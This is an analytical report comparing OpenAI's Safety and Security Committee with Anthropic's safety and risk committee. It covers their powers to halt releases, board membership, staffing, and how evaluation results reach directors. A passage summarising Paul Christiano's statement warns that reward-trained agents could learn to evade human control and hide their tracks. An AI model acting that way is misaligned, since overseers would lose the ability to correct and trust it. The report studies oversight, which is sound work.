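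Paragraph 11 does not cover the opposite case, in which a model crosses a threshold and management wants an exception. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced in 2024, the SSC approves the safety framework, so it may also be able to approve a looser one. Strong terms would forbid exceptions for a single launch, or at least require the committee to publish its reasons for granting one.

The paragraph also refers to halting "the release of models or AI systems" but does not mention training or internal deployment. If restricting staff use of an unreleased model counts as a mitigation measure, as it seems to, the SSC could order it. OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the most severe measure the paragraph allows, and that halting a training run goes beyond it. The omission matters because a model can do damage without involving any customer, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

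### Decisions on the mission alone

Under paragraph 8, the commercial company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, must require the board to consider only OpenAI's mission when it deals with safety and security issues. The board may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware normally requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance interests, but this provision replaces that requirement for safety decisions.

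SSC members already owed their duties to the nonprofit and its mission, so the paragraph mainly affects the commercial company's board. If the SSC halts a launch, that board cannot properly resist on the ground that the delay will cost investors money.

Yet the mission can also support releasing a model. Its aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with very broad human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's summary includes the technology's "safe development and distribution" in that aim. An executive could argue in good faith that holding back a model would deprive patients of new medicines, let a less careful rival take the lead, or reduce the revenue that pays for safety research. These are all arguments about the mission, and paragraph 8 gives directors no rule for weighing them against a small chance of catastrophe.

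It would also be hard to prove a director's motives. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI offered two safeguards in the memorandum. The SSC's chair may not be a director of the commercial company, and directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission. The commercial company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

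### What the SSC has a right to see

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised that company leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. Under such a clause, management chooses which results to present, how to word them and, in practice, which releases count as major. The company also promised regular technical reports, post-release monitoring reports, and "regular engagement with representatives" of its safety and security teams. Contact with those teams is more valuable than another briefing if the committee can choose whom it meets and speak to them alone. OpenAI did not commit to either condition.

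Paragraph 10 of the memorandum gives the chair the firmer right to follow the commercial company's board. That right also covers meetings of the board's committees and any information about AI safety and security that the company shares with the board outside its regular papers. Management therefore cannot give the commercial board a warning about a model and keep it from the chair.

If Clovis had been under the same rule, the chair of a safety committee would have received the slides marked "Unconfirmed", but would have had no right to see the statisticians' warning to senior clinical staff. The rule also gives access only to the chair. Other SSC members who sit on the commercial company's board see its papers as directors, but the memorandum gives them no separate right to those papers as committee members.

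Paragraph 13 offers a less obvious route to information. It requires the commercial company to give the nonprofit free access to its employees, research and AI models where the nonprofit reasonably needs them to support its mission. If the two organisations disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On a generous reading, the SSC could ask an OpenAI engineer to rerun an evaluation on an unreleased model. But the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, so the committee might need the full board's support in a dispute. The paragraph also does not mention safety oversight and may have been written mainly for the nonprofit's charitable projects.

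### Money, meetings and reports

The SSC has free use of OpenAI's own staff, but the memorandum gives it no budget and no explicit right to hire outside advisers, although the unpublished consent might. An engineer on loan from the commercial company returns to work for the executives whose evaluation she has checked. Paragraph 20 lets California's attorney general hire experts to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control, and requires the nonprofit to reimburse the reasonable cost. The same provision, written for the SSC, would make a good budget clause.

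The memorandum also doesn't set a minimum number of SSC meetings or require minutes, whereas the bank rule does both. Quarterly meetings alone would be too infrequent for an AI developer, because a model could finish testing a week after one meeting and go on sale long before the next. The strong clause in the table therefore ties extra meetings to releases and incidents. Without minutes, nobody can later establish whether directors knew about a problem, and the directors can lose track of which promised repairs are overdue.

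OpenAI's reporting duties to California largely do not involve the SSC. Under paragraph 18, members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the commercial company must be available every quarter. The paragraph does not mention the SSC, so state officials could attend a full year of these meetings without hearing from its chair, though they can presumably ask for him. The commercial company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, but it need not disclose what the SSC approved, delayed or stopped.

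Some secrecy is defensible. News that a committee had halted a model because of a security flaw might help attackers, and directors may speak more freely in private. A yearly count of decisions would reveal very little about security flaws or private discussions. It would also show whether the committee has ever halted or changed a release, which Kolter declined to say.

### Who may change the terms

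The SSC's position depends on three documents, and some are easier to change than others. The mission-only rule is in the commercial company's certificate of incorporation, the hardest of the three to amend. The approval right is in the contract between the nonprofit and the commercial company. Both parties can amend it by agreement, but they must promptly send California any material amendment. The committee's general authority comes from the 2024 consent, which the nonprofit's board could ordinarily replace with a new resolution.

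OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and Delaware is to receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice gives officials time to object, but not a veto. The memorandum requires at least 21 days' notice for a change of control or of the commercial company's mission. It sets no period for changes to the SSC, so OpenAI might claim to have complied by giving notice the day before.

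OpenAI and California could disagree about how far OpenAI may change the SSC's powers. California could argue that OpenAI cannot remove the power to halt releases, even with notice, because the memorandum says the SSC "will continue to have" it. OpenAI could reply that a duty to announce material changes makes sense only if it is allowed to make them. The dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

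State officials may be the only outsiders able to bring such a case. The nonprofit has no stockholders, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice describes them as "all of humanity". An attorney general has a strong legal position but many other duties, and may know little about the SSC beyond what OpenAI sends.

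The memorandum attaches neither the consent nor the approval contract, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published either since. The consent would probably show whether the SSC can act without the full board, and it might contain clauses on meetings, advisers and voting. The contract would show which actions need approval. California should have a copy, because OpenAI agreed to provide one promptly. A request under the state's public records law would be an obvious next step, though the attorney general's office might refuse it. Aprill complains more generally that organisations like OpenAI are "not required to make very much public".

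### Anthropic's committee

The public learned of Anthropic's safety and risk committee on 26 October 2026 from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Sharma describes the committee as helping to oversee safety and security, which could mean anything from reading a quarterly report to approving each launch. It has not been established whether the committee can stop a release.

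Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the amendment filled in most of the financial figures missing from the first version. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also added text on AI safety. It is unclear whether the new text changed anything about the committee.

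Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing. The National Law Review has compared these versions for changes in the financial disclosures. Comparing their sections on the board could show whether Anthropic planned the committee before it signed the White House Accord in September.

The known roles in stopping a release at Anthropic are those that its safety framework, the scaling policy, gives to executives, the full board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads version 3.0 of the policy as giving the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Trust a chance to veto big advances in capability. He regards these as among the policy's more meaningful provisions but stresses that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. The safety and risk committee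 could have a part in this process, for example by examining the evidence before the full board votes.

Anthropic's directors also work under a different legal standard from the one OpenAI accepted. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance investors' financial interests with other interests, including the company's stated public benefit, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. A member of Anthropic's committee may therefore weigh what a delay would cost investors, which OpenAI's structure does not allow. The difference may be small in practice, because directors have a lot of freedom in how they strike that balance, but it changes what an executive can openly say when asking them to let a launch proceed.

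Anthropic's arrangement is simpler in one respect, because its committee belongs to the board of the company that builds the models. The board could give the committee an approval right by resolution, without a contract between two organisations, and could normally remove that right the same way. The Trust's trustees can elect and remove most of the directors, which gives them some influence over a board that weakened its own committee. But replacing directors to protect the right would be slow and conspicuous, and the trustees would first have to learn that the committee's terms had changed.

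Stock exchange rules may add less protection at Anthropic than at other listed companies. Because the Trust controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some requirements for independent committees. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The surest way to keep executives off the safety and risk committee is to write that into the committee's terms.

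The table compares the two committees. The committee's written terms would settle the entries marked "not established".

| Clause | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's safety and risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Committee of the nonprofit's board, outside the company that builds the models | Committee of the board of the company that builds the models |
| Scope | "Safety and security" in model development and deployment, without a definition | Helps to oversee the safety and security of models; exact scope not established |
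| Power to approve | Approval right under a contract; extent unclear | Not established |
| Power to halt | May halt a release even if thresholds permit it | Not established |
| Permitted reasons | The mission alone | A balance of stockholders, affected people and the public benefit |
| Information | Briefings from leadership; the chair may attend the commercial board's meetings and receives its papers | Not established |
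| Reporting | No duty in the memorandum to publish its decisions | Not established |
| Meetings | No minimum in the memorandum | Not established |
| Budget | None in the memorandum; the nonprofit has free access to company staff and models | Not established |
| Changes | The nonprofit's board, with advance notice to California of material changes | Not established; a board can normally change its own committees' terms |

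OpenAI's column is fuller mainly because two state governments negotiated with the company and published the results, so the difference is not evidence that Anthropic's committee is weaker. Anthropic could fill most of its column by publishing the committee's terms. OpenAI could clear up much of the doubt in its column by releasing the consent and the contract.

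## Choosing the members and giving them staff

The power to halt releases is useful only if directors are willing to use it and can tell when they should. A board therefore wants committee members who are independent of management and investors, understand the tests, and have time to study them. Few people meet all three conditions. Many experts have worked for a developer, and directors without such ties often run large companies in other industries. Staff can make up for some of what the members lack.

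### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace any of them at any time. So far it has mostly appointed its own directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, and all except Kolter also sit on the commercial board. OpenAI says the overlap helps the mission and commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance".

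Sharing directors between the two boards has some advantages. A director on both boards hears about the company's plans early, and if the SSC wants to delay a launch, several of the commercial directors already know why. Two boards with no members in common might delay a release for weeks while they argued.

The disadvantage is that the Foundation's directors largely supervise themselves. If the commercial board mishandled a dangerous model, its own members would make up most of the group deciding whether to dismiss them. The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions helps, but it doesn't cover a dual director's other work. A director who has approved an ambitious sales plan may find it hard to disregard that plan when reviewing safety results.

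The overlap grew in July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's website profiles both men's companies as customers. An executive whose company relies on OpenAI's products may have his own reasons to want the next model released on time. The coalition argues that most of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgement, although Altman is the only one who works for OpenAI. The commercial board itself decides whether such a tie compromises a director's independence.

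### Why the SSC's chair has only one seat

The memorandum with California keeps the SSC's chair off the commercial board. A director of the commercial company must weigh stockholders' interests in every decision that isn't about safety or security. Kolter, the chair, owes his duties only to the nonprofit and its mission, so he never has to work out whether a decision falls under that exception. This separation matters most for the chair, who usually has the most influence over what a committee discusses and how hard it presses management.

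In return, Kolter gives up a vote on the commercial company's budget and on who runs it. He can object at its board meetings but cannot vote.

The other long-standing members of the SSC have seats on both boards. Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive, belonged to the original committee of May 2024. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined that June, according to OpenAI. Altman and Taylor later left the committee, and Kolter took over as chair. Once the 2025 restructuring had created the two boards, three of the committee's four members were also directors of the company they oversaw. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so if nobody else has joined or left, company directors now hold three of the five seats, which is still a majority.

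### Did Christiano's appointment meet the deadline?

OpenAI also promised the two attorneys general that a second Foundation director would stay off the commercial board. It had one year from the restructuring, announced on 28 October 2025, to designate that director. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet done so.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the Foundation and the commercial company. The Foundation's own announcement, which is better evidence, describes him as a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer at the company.

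On those facts, the appointment met the duty about seven weeks early. The Foundation wrote that the appointment "builds on" the governance structure and the commitments to the attorneys general, but it did not mention the deadline or claim to have met the duty. OpenAI had said earlier that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which sounds like an existing director giving up a commercial seat. But as Not For Private Gain summarises the duty, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board, so a newcomer counts.

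OpenAI kept its promise by choosing a newcomer, without asking anyone to leave the commercial board, so the share of Foundation directors who sit on both boards hardly shrank. Assuming no departures, it is now nine of eleven, compared with seven of eight before the July and September appointments.

### An expert joins the SSC

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body where he has worked on evaluating advanced models.

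In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves, and that each improvement would then produce better researchers, possibly fast enough to reach AI far beyond human ability within months. He also warned that developers train their agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to evade human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents had made this second danger more than theoretical.

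Christiano did not believe that the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He listed slowing development where necessary as one of the things a developer could do on its own.

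On a favourable reading, the appointment gave the SSC a member who can challenge the design of a test without first asking management to explain it. Kolter is also a machine-learning researcher, so the committee already had some expertise, but a lone expert has nobody to catch his mistakes. With two experts, the other members can hear them disagree. Christiano's public statement may also make him harder to ignore, because a resignation over safety would attract attention.

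The less favourable reading is that his appointment gives one company a part-time overseer while partly depriving the public of an outside examiner of the whole industry. A footnote to the Foundation's announcement states that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI "as well as all model evaluations". The second recusal presumably exists because a director of one developer should not examine its rivals' models, but it means that CAISI can no longer use him to evaluate any developer's models.

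How much CAISI lost depends on how much evaluation work he was still doing there, which is unclear, and on whether his colleagues can replace him. The SSC can halt a release, so his judgement may have more effect at OpenAI than it did in government. The move looks good for the oversight of OpenAI, but it is a loss for the oversight of Anthropic or Google.

His career also shows how small the pool of candidates is. Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and resigned before he took a government post in 2024, according to a press report quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. A rule against any past tie to a developer would have kept him off the SSC. A narrower rule could require members to disclose and sell any shares in the developer. The Foundation didn't say in its announcement whether Christiano, a former employee,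 has any.

### Anthropic's two members

Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell bring a different kind of experience to Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Neither is an AI researcher or an Anthropic employee. Narasimhan is a physician-scientist who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic adds former Microsoft, GM executive Chris Liddell to board* (2026) reports that Liddell, besides his time in the White House, has been an executive at Microsoft and General Motors.

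Narasimhan has taken medicines through approval, so he should be quick to ask whether testers changed their measure of success halfway. A drug company has to choose that measure before a trial and then report it, which Clovis failed to do. Narasimhan would probably need help to judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was too easy. Liddell's experience should be more useful for questions about management and government than for the tests themselves. The committee therefore depends more on outside technical help than OpenAI's does.

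A committee of two is also very small. It can deadlock, and if Narasimhan is busy with Novartis's quarterly results in the week of a launch, only Liddell is available.

The Trust appointed Narasimhan. It is less clear how Liddell, who joined in February 2026, got his seat. According to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the source it checked for his appointment did not specify whether the Trust or the stockholders had elected him. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it named seven directors and stated that the Trust's appointees were now a majority, so there were at least four. If Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held the stockholders' seats, Liddell must have been one of the Trust's four. Anthropic did not confirm that division.

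### Who elects Anthropic's directors

According to the company's share filing, the Trust and the seven co-founders elect different directors. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value and lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so investors who buy ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to vote the share.

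Press accounts differ on how many board seats the Trust controls. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and the other stockholders elect three. In that account, the Trust also nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

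The best-supported reading is that the Trust fills three Class T seats freely and needs consent for a fourth, which would make the two versions compatible. The commentator thezvi, who went through the filing in detail, supports this reading when he describes the Class T directors as a majority "except one of those seats is trickier". HeadTopics is a weak source for the exact rule, since it used AI to help compile its story from other press reports and gives the founders 51% of the vote instead of 50.1%. The S-1's description of the board would settle the exact terms.

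The condition could affect whether the safety and risk committee keeps its powers. If the board split three to three on a proposal to remove them, the seventh director would decide, and the Trust could not replace that director without the nominating committee's consent. The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, so an executive would have a say in who holds the deciding vote on her own company's safety oversight. It isn't clear who holds the seventh seat now.

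The Trust is not wholly separate from management either. Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to the press report about Christiano. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with the company", Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them. The trustees have no financial stake, which protects them from one kind of pressure, but they may lack the knowledge to judge a safety committee's work. Thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body.

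### How many hours a release gets

A rough calculation shows what part-time membership means for a single release. The main public record of a model's tests is its system card, a document in which the developer describes its evaluations and safeguards. All the figures below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- A member spends 100 hours a year on the committee.
- Regular meetings, policy and incidents take 40 of those hours.
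- The committee reviews eight major releases a year and meets for two hours on each.
- A system card has 200 pages, and a careful reader needs three minutes per page.

The member has 60 hours for eight releases, or 7.5 hours each. The meeting takes two of those hours, which leaves 5.5 for reading, enough for 110 pages. Reading the whole card carefully once would take ten hours.

| Change to the assumptions | Reading time per release | Pages a member can read |
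|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 hours | 110 of 200 |
| Twelve releases a year | 3 hours | 60 of 200 |
| A 300-page card | 5.5 hours | 110 of 300 |
| 200 hours a year on the committee | 18 hours | All 200, with 8 hours to spare |

Members can divide the card among themselves. On the original assumptions, five members would each read 40 pages in two hours and have 3.5 hours left for questions. Two members, as at Anthropic, would each read 100 pages in five hours and have half an hour left. But a member who reads only the chapter on biological weapons cannot notice if it contradicts the chapter on safeguards.

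The card is also a summary, so the committee may need the underlying information and someone to read it. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the SSC had often asked for more information or data before its "final review" of a model.

A board could ask committee members for more of their time. A chair who worked half the week could read every card and much of the underlying evidence. But most people who run companies or laboratories couldn't take the job, and a director who lived on the fee might be less willing to anger the people who could end her appointment. The committee could also review fewer releases, at the risk of skipping one that needed review.

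### Staff of the committee's own

Hiring staff is probably the cheapest way to add hours. One full-time analyst working 1,600 hours a year would have 200 hours for each of the eight releases, compared with a combined 37.5 hours for five members on the original assumptions. The analyst could read the whole card, compare it with the test results and give directors a short list of questions before they met management. Internal auditors and outside evaluators can do some of this checking, but they have other work and clients.

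An analyst brings back part of the original problem, because directors would again be reading someone's summary. But she would have no launch to defend, provided that the committee hires her, sets her pay and is the only body that can dismiss her. Management may still treat her as an opponent and tell her as little as it can. Each additional person with access to unreleased models is also another possible source of leaks.

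The SSC probably has no such staff. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain found "no public evidence" that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March, and those the coalition could identify worked on grants and general operations. The nonprofit had no chief executive. The agreement requiring the commercial company to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources is not public.

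The coalition also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked in the Musk case whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the commercial company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony suggests that he expects the safety expertise to be in the company that the committee oversees. It doesn't prove that the SSC works without help, because the question was about research.

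Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI and relied on public information, so it could have missed engineers whom the company assigned to the SSC without announcing it. The coalition's report also predates Christiano's appointment, but he is another part-time director and does not fill the gap in staff. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since answered the finding or hired anyone for the committee. The coalition asked for specific figures on the SSC's money, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology in the commercial company's first annual report on its mission, which was due around the end of October 2026.

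## How evaluation results reach directors

Several groups handle a test result before a safety committee sees it, and directors come last in the published procedures of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The information that reaches directors is most likely to leave out tests that went badly, doubts about whether a test measured the right thing, and disagreements among staff. Directors are also likely to have less time to read it.

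### From OpenAI's testers to the SSC

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how evaluation results reach the company's directors. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, when it published a second document to meet new legal requirements.

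Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a danger threshold. Testers are supposed to use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, because the model could otherwise score low just by declining to answer. OpenAI can then check the automated results with slower methods, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

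Testers first pass their results to the people who write the Capabilities Report, which contains the results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The report's writers decide what is noteworthy. The framework does not name them, but they probably belong to the preparedness team, which OpenAI described in early 2025 as responsible for identifying and measuring dangerous capabilities. Suppose a hacking test crashed twice, and the tester suspects that the third run gave the model too little time. A report with only the third score would be accurate, but it would leave out the failed runs and the tester's doubt.

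Such doubts do arise. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. According to the review, which is kept on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), an internal report had disclosed the gap, so the doubt was passed on at least once.

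At OpenAI, the Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group of safety leaders. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research first. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the SAG may conclude that the model does not have "High" capability and recommend no further action. Because this step turns uncertain evidence into a category, a director who hears only "below High" cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold.

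In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Directors need to know about that difficulty as much as the determination itself.

When a model needs new protections, OpenAI's staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. The SAG also affects what directors see by deciding, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model, since a model outside the framework needs neither report.

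The SAG then sends its recommendation and reasons to the chief executive or someone he designates. Dissent is most at risk of being lost at this step, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning but not minority views. The chair settles disagreements, and leadership appoints both the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". This could be useful in an emergency, but it would also let leadership bypass the people who are supposed to examine the evidence.

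The SSC is last in the reporting chain. Under the framework, the committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" when its oversight role makes this necessary. Visibility into processes might mean a thorough account of one model's tests or a diagram of how testing works. The framework does not entitle the SSC to either of the two reports or set a minimum reading time before a launch. OpenAI's employees have a clearer entitlement in one respect, since any of them may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation.

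The SSC could close much of this gap itself with a standing demand for both reports on every covered model. Kolter testified that the committee often asked for more data before its final review, which suggests that directors use their power to ask and that the first set of papers was often not enough.

OpenAI originally gave the SAG a closer connection to directors. In the company's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the group was meant to prepare both leadership and the board for safety decisions. In the 2025 version, its recommendations go to leadership. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document of May 2026, the company will present material updates of that document to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for following the European code. Directors will therefore hear when those rules change, but not necessarily how a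 model performed under them.

### From Anthropic's testers to the board and the Trust

Anthropic's reporting process centres on a Risk Report, which covers all its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. The latest procedure found is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. They can use outside tests as well as their own, and Anthropic (2025) named METR and the British and American government institutes among its evaluators. Colleagues then comment on the draft, looking especially for weak methods and missing evidence.

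The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. After approving the report, they must "promptly share their decision(s), the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

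This is a firmer promise than OpenAI's. Directors receive the document that the executives used, along with their colleagues' criticisms of it, so they can check whether the final text answers the objections. A doubt about method is more likely to reach them when the critic's own words accompany the report. The drafters may still leave out doubts that no tester wrote down, and a critic who knows that the chief executive will read her comments may soften them.

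The chief executive and the scaling officer receive "any available external feedback", but the list of papers for the board and the Trust mentions only internal feedback. If an outside evaluator told Anthropic that a test was too easy, this clause would not require the executives to pass the comment on to the board or the Trust. The omission may be a drafting error, and directors can ask for such comments if they know about them.

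The two executives who forward the papers to directors have already approved the report. The scaling officer also interprets the policy and receives staff reports of possible breaches, so one person has a large influence over what counts as a problem. Directors usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it, but the board and the Trust get a vote when a case relies on comparisons with other companies' systems. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on such a comparison, while version 3.4 of the policy requires the comparison to play "a major role". Executives therefore have some room to judge whether directors get a vote or a notification.

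The information that directors receive can also be out of date. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, on a schedule that is not tied to releases. Each report may describe the position as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so directors could be relying on a description about seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not clearly require executives to send these analyses to the board in the same way as Risk Reports.

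When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so a director who reads the report promptly will do so without their views. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review first. At present it must commission a full review only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

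The Trust gained that right in April 2026, along with the rights to approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy gives the board only a consulting role in choosing reviewers. The board gets quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, which may alert it to problems understated in the Risk Report. Under the policy, all these papers go to the full board, and it is unclear whether the new safety and risk committee reads them first.

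### Briefings, reports and demands

OpenAI and Anthropic use different verbs to describe what directors and trustees are to receive, and under each company's wording a different person controls the content.

| Entitlement | Wording in use | What arrives | Who chooses the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is briefed | Anthropic will "regularly brief" the Trust; OpenAI's SSC gets "visibility into processes" | A talk, slides or a summary | Management |
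| Receives the report | Anthropic's board and Trust get "the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" | The document behind the decision | The authors and their critics, subject to the executives' approval of the report |
| May demand | OpenAI's SSC can "require reports and information" from leadership | An answer to the directors' question | Directors choose the question; management finds the answer |

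Briefings are the weakest way for directors to learn about evaluation results, although they do let directors ask questions. Directors can use a right to demand information only if they suspect that there is something to find. A committee therefore needs both automatic reports, which tell directors which tests took place, and a right to demand more, which lets them follow up.

Delaware law lets Anthropic's directors inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role, even though the company's policy does not mention this power. The rule helps Kolter and Christiano less, because they are directors of the OpenAI Foundation and most of the evidence belongs to the commercial company. They depend more on the wording of OpenAI's framework and its memorandum with California.

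### How quickly a reservation can disappear

Suppose a tester has a serious reservation about a result. In OpenAI's process, it must pass into the Capabilities Report, then into the SAG's conclusions, then to leadership, and finally to the SSC. If each of these four handovers independently has an 80% chance of preserving the reservation, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance that it reaches the SSC is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The directors would miss more than half of such reservations, even though each handover preserves most of those it receives.

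The committee could also have a second channel, such as an evaluator who tests the model independently and reports directly to the committee. If this channel catches 30% of the reservations, regardless of what happens in the main chain, the probability that both channels miss a reservation is 0.59 × 0.70, or about 41%. The committee would therefore hear of about 59% of them.

How much a second channel helps directors depends on where it gets its evidence. An outside reviewer who starts from the Capabilities Report cannot catch a reservation that was never included in it, and one who reads only management's finished report to the board cannot see what executives left out.

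| Arrangement | Share of reservations that reach the committee |
|---|---|
| Four handovers | 41% |
| Three handovers, with one step removed | 51% |
| Four handovers, each preserving 90% | 66% |
| Four handovers, plus an independent channel that catches 30% | 59% |
| Four handovers, plus a reviewer who catches 30% of what reaches the first written report | 53% |
| Four handovers, plus a channel that uses only the final management report | 41% |

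All the probabilities are invented, and real handovers are not independent. If the same 80% of reservations were alarming enough to survive every step, 80% would reach the board. An embarrassing reservation raised in the week of a launch might have much less than a 41% chance of getting there. Some reservations should also be dropped, because a colleague has answered them. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating how much any real committee misses. Shortening the chain and finding a separate source of evidence both help, but having a second person read the same summary may add nothing.

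### What OpenAI's earlier board did not hear

Former OpenAI directors have complained that important news reached them late or by accident. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman replied that he disagreed with her recollection of events. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its staff may not have thought the board needed to be told. If so, a rule requiring management to brief directors on "major" releases might not have covered ChatGPT.

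A second complaint concerns safety reviews, though accounts differ on which model was involved and what Altman said. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes a test that Microsoft ran in India with a version of GPT-4 before its public release, without the required approval from OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board. According to Hagey, one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the lapse from an employee in the hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

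Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had given The New York Times a similar but more cautious account in 2024. He said Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, and that he had been told the joint board had not approved it. Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model and later withdrew the denial.

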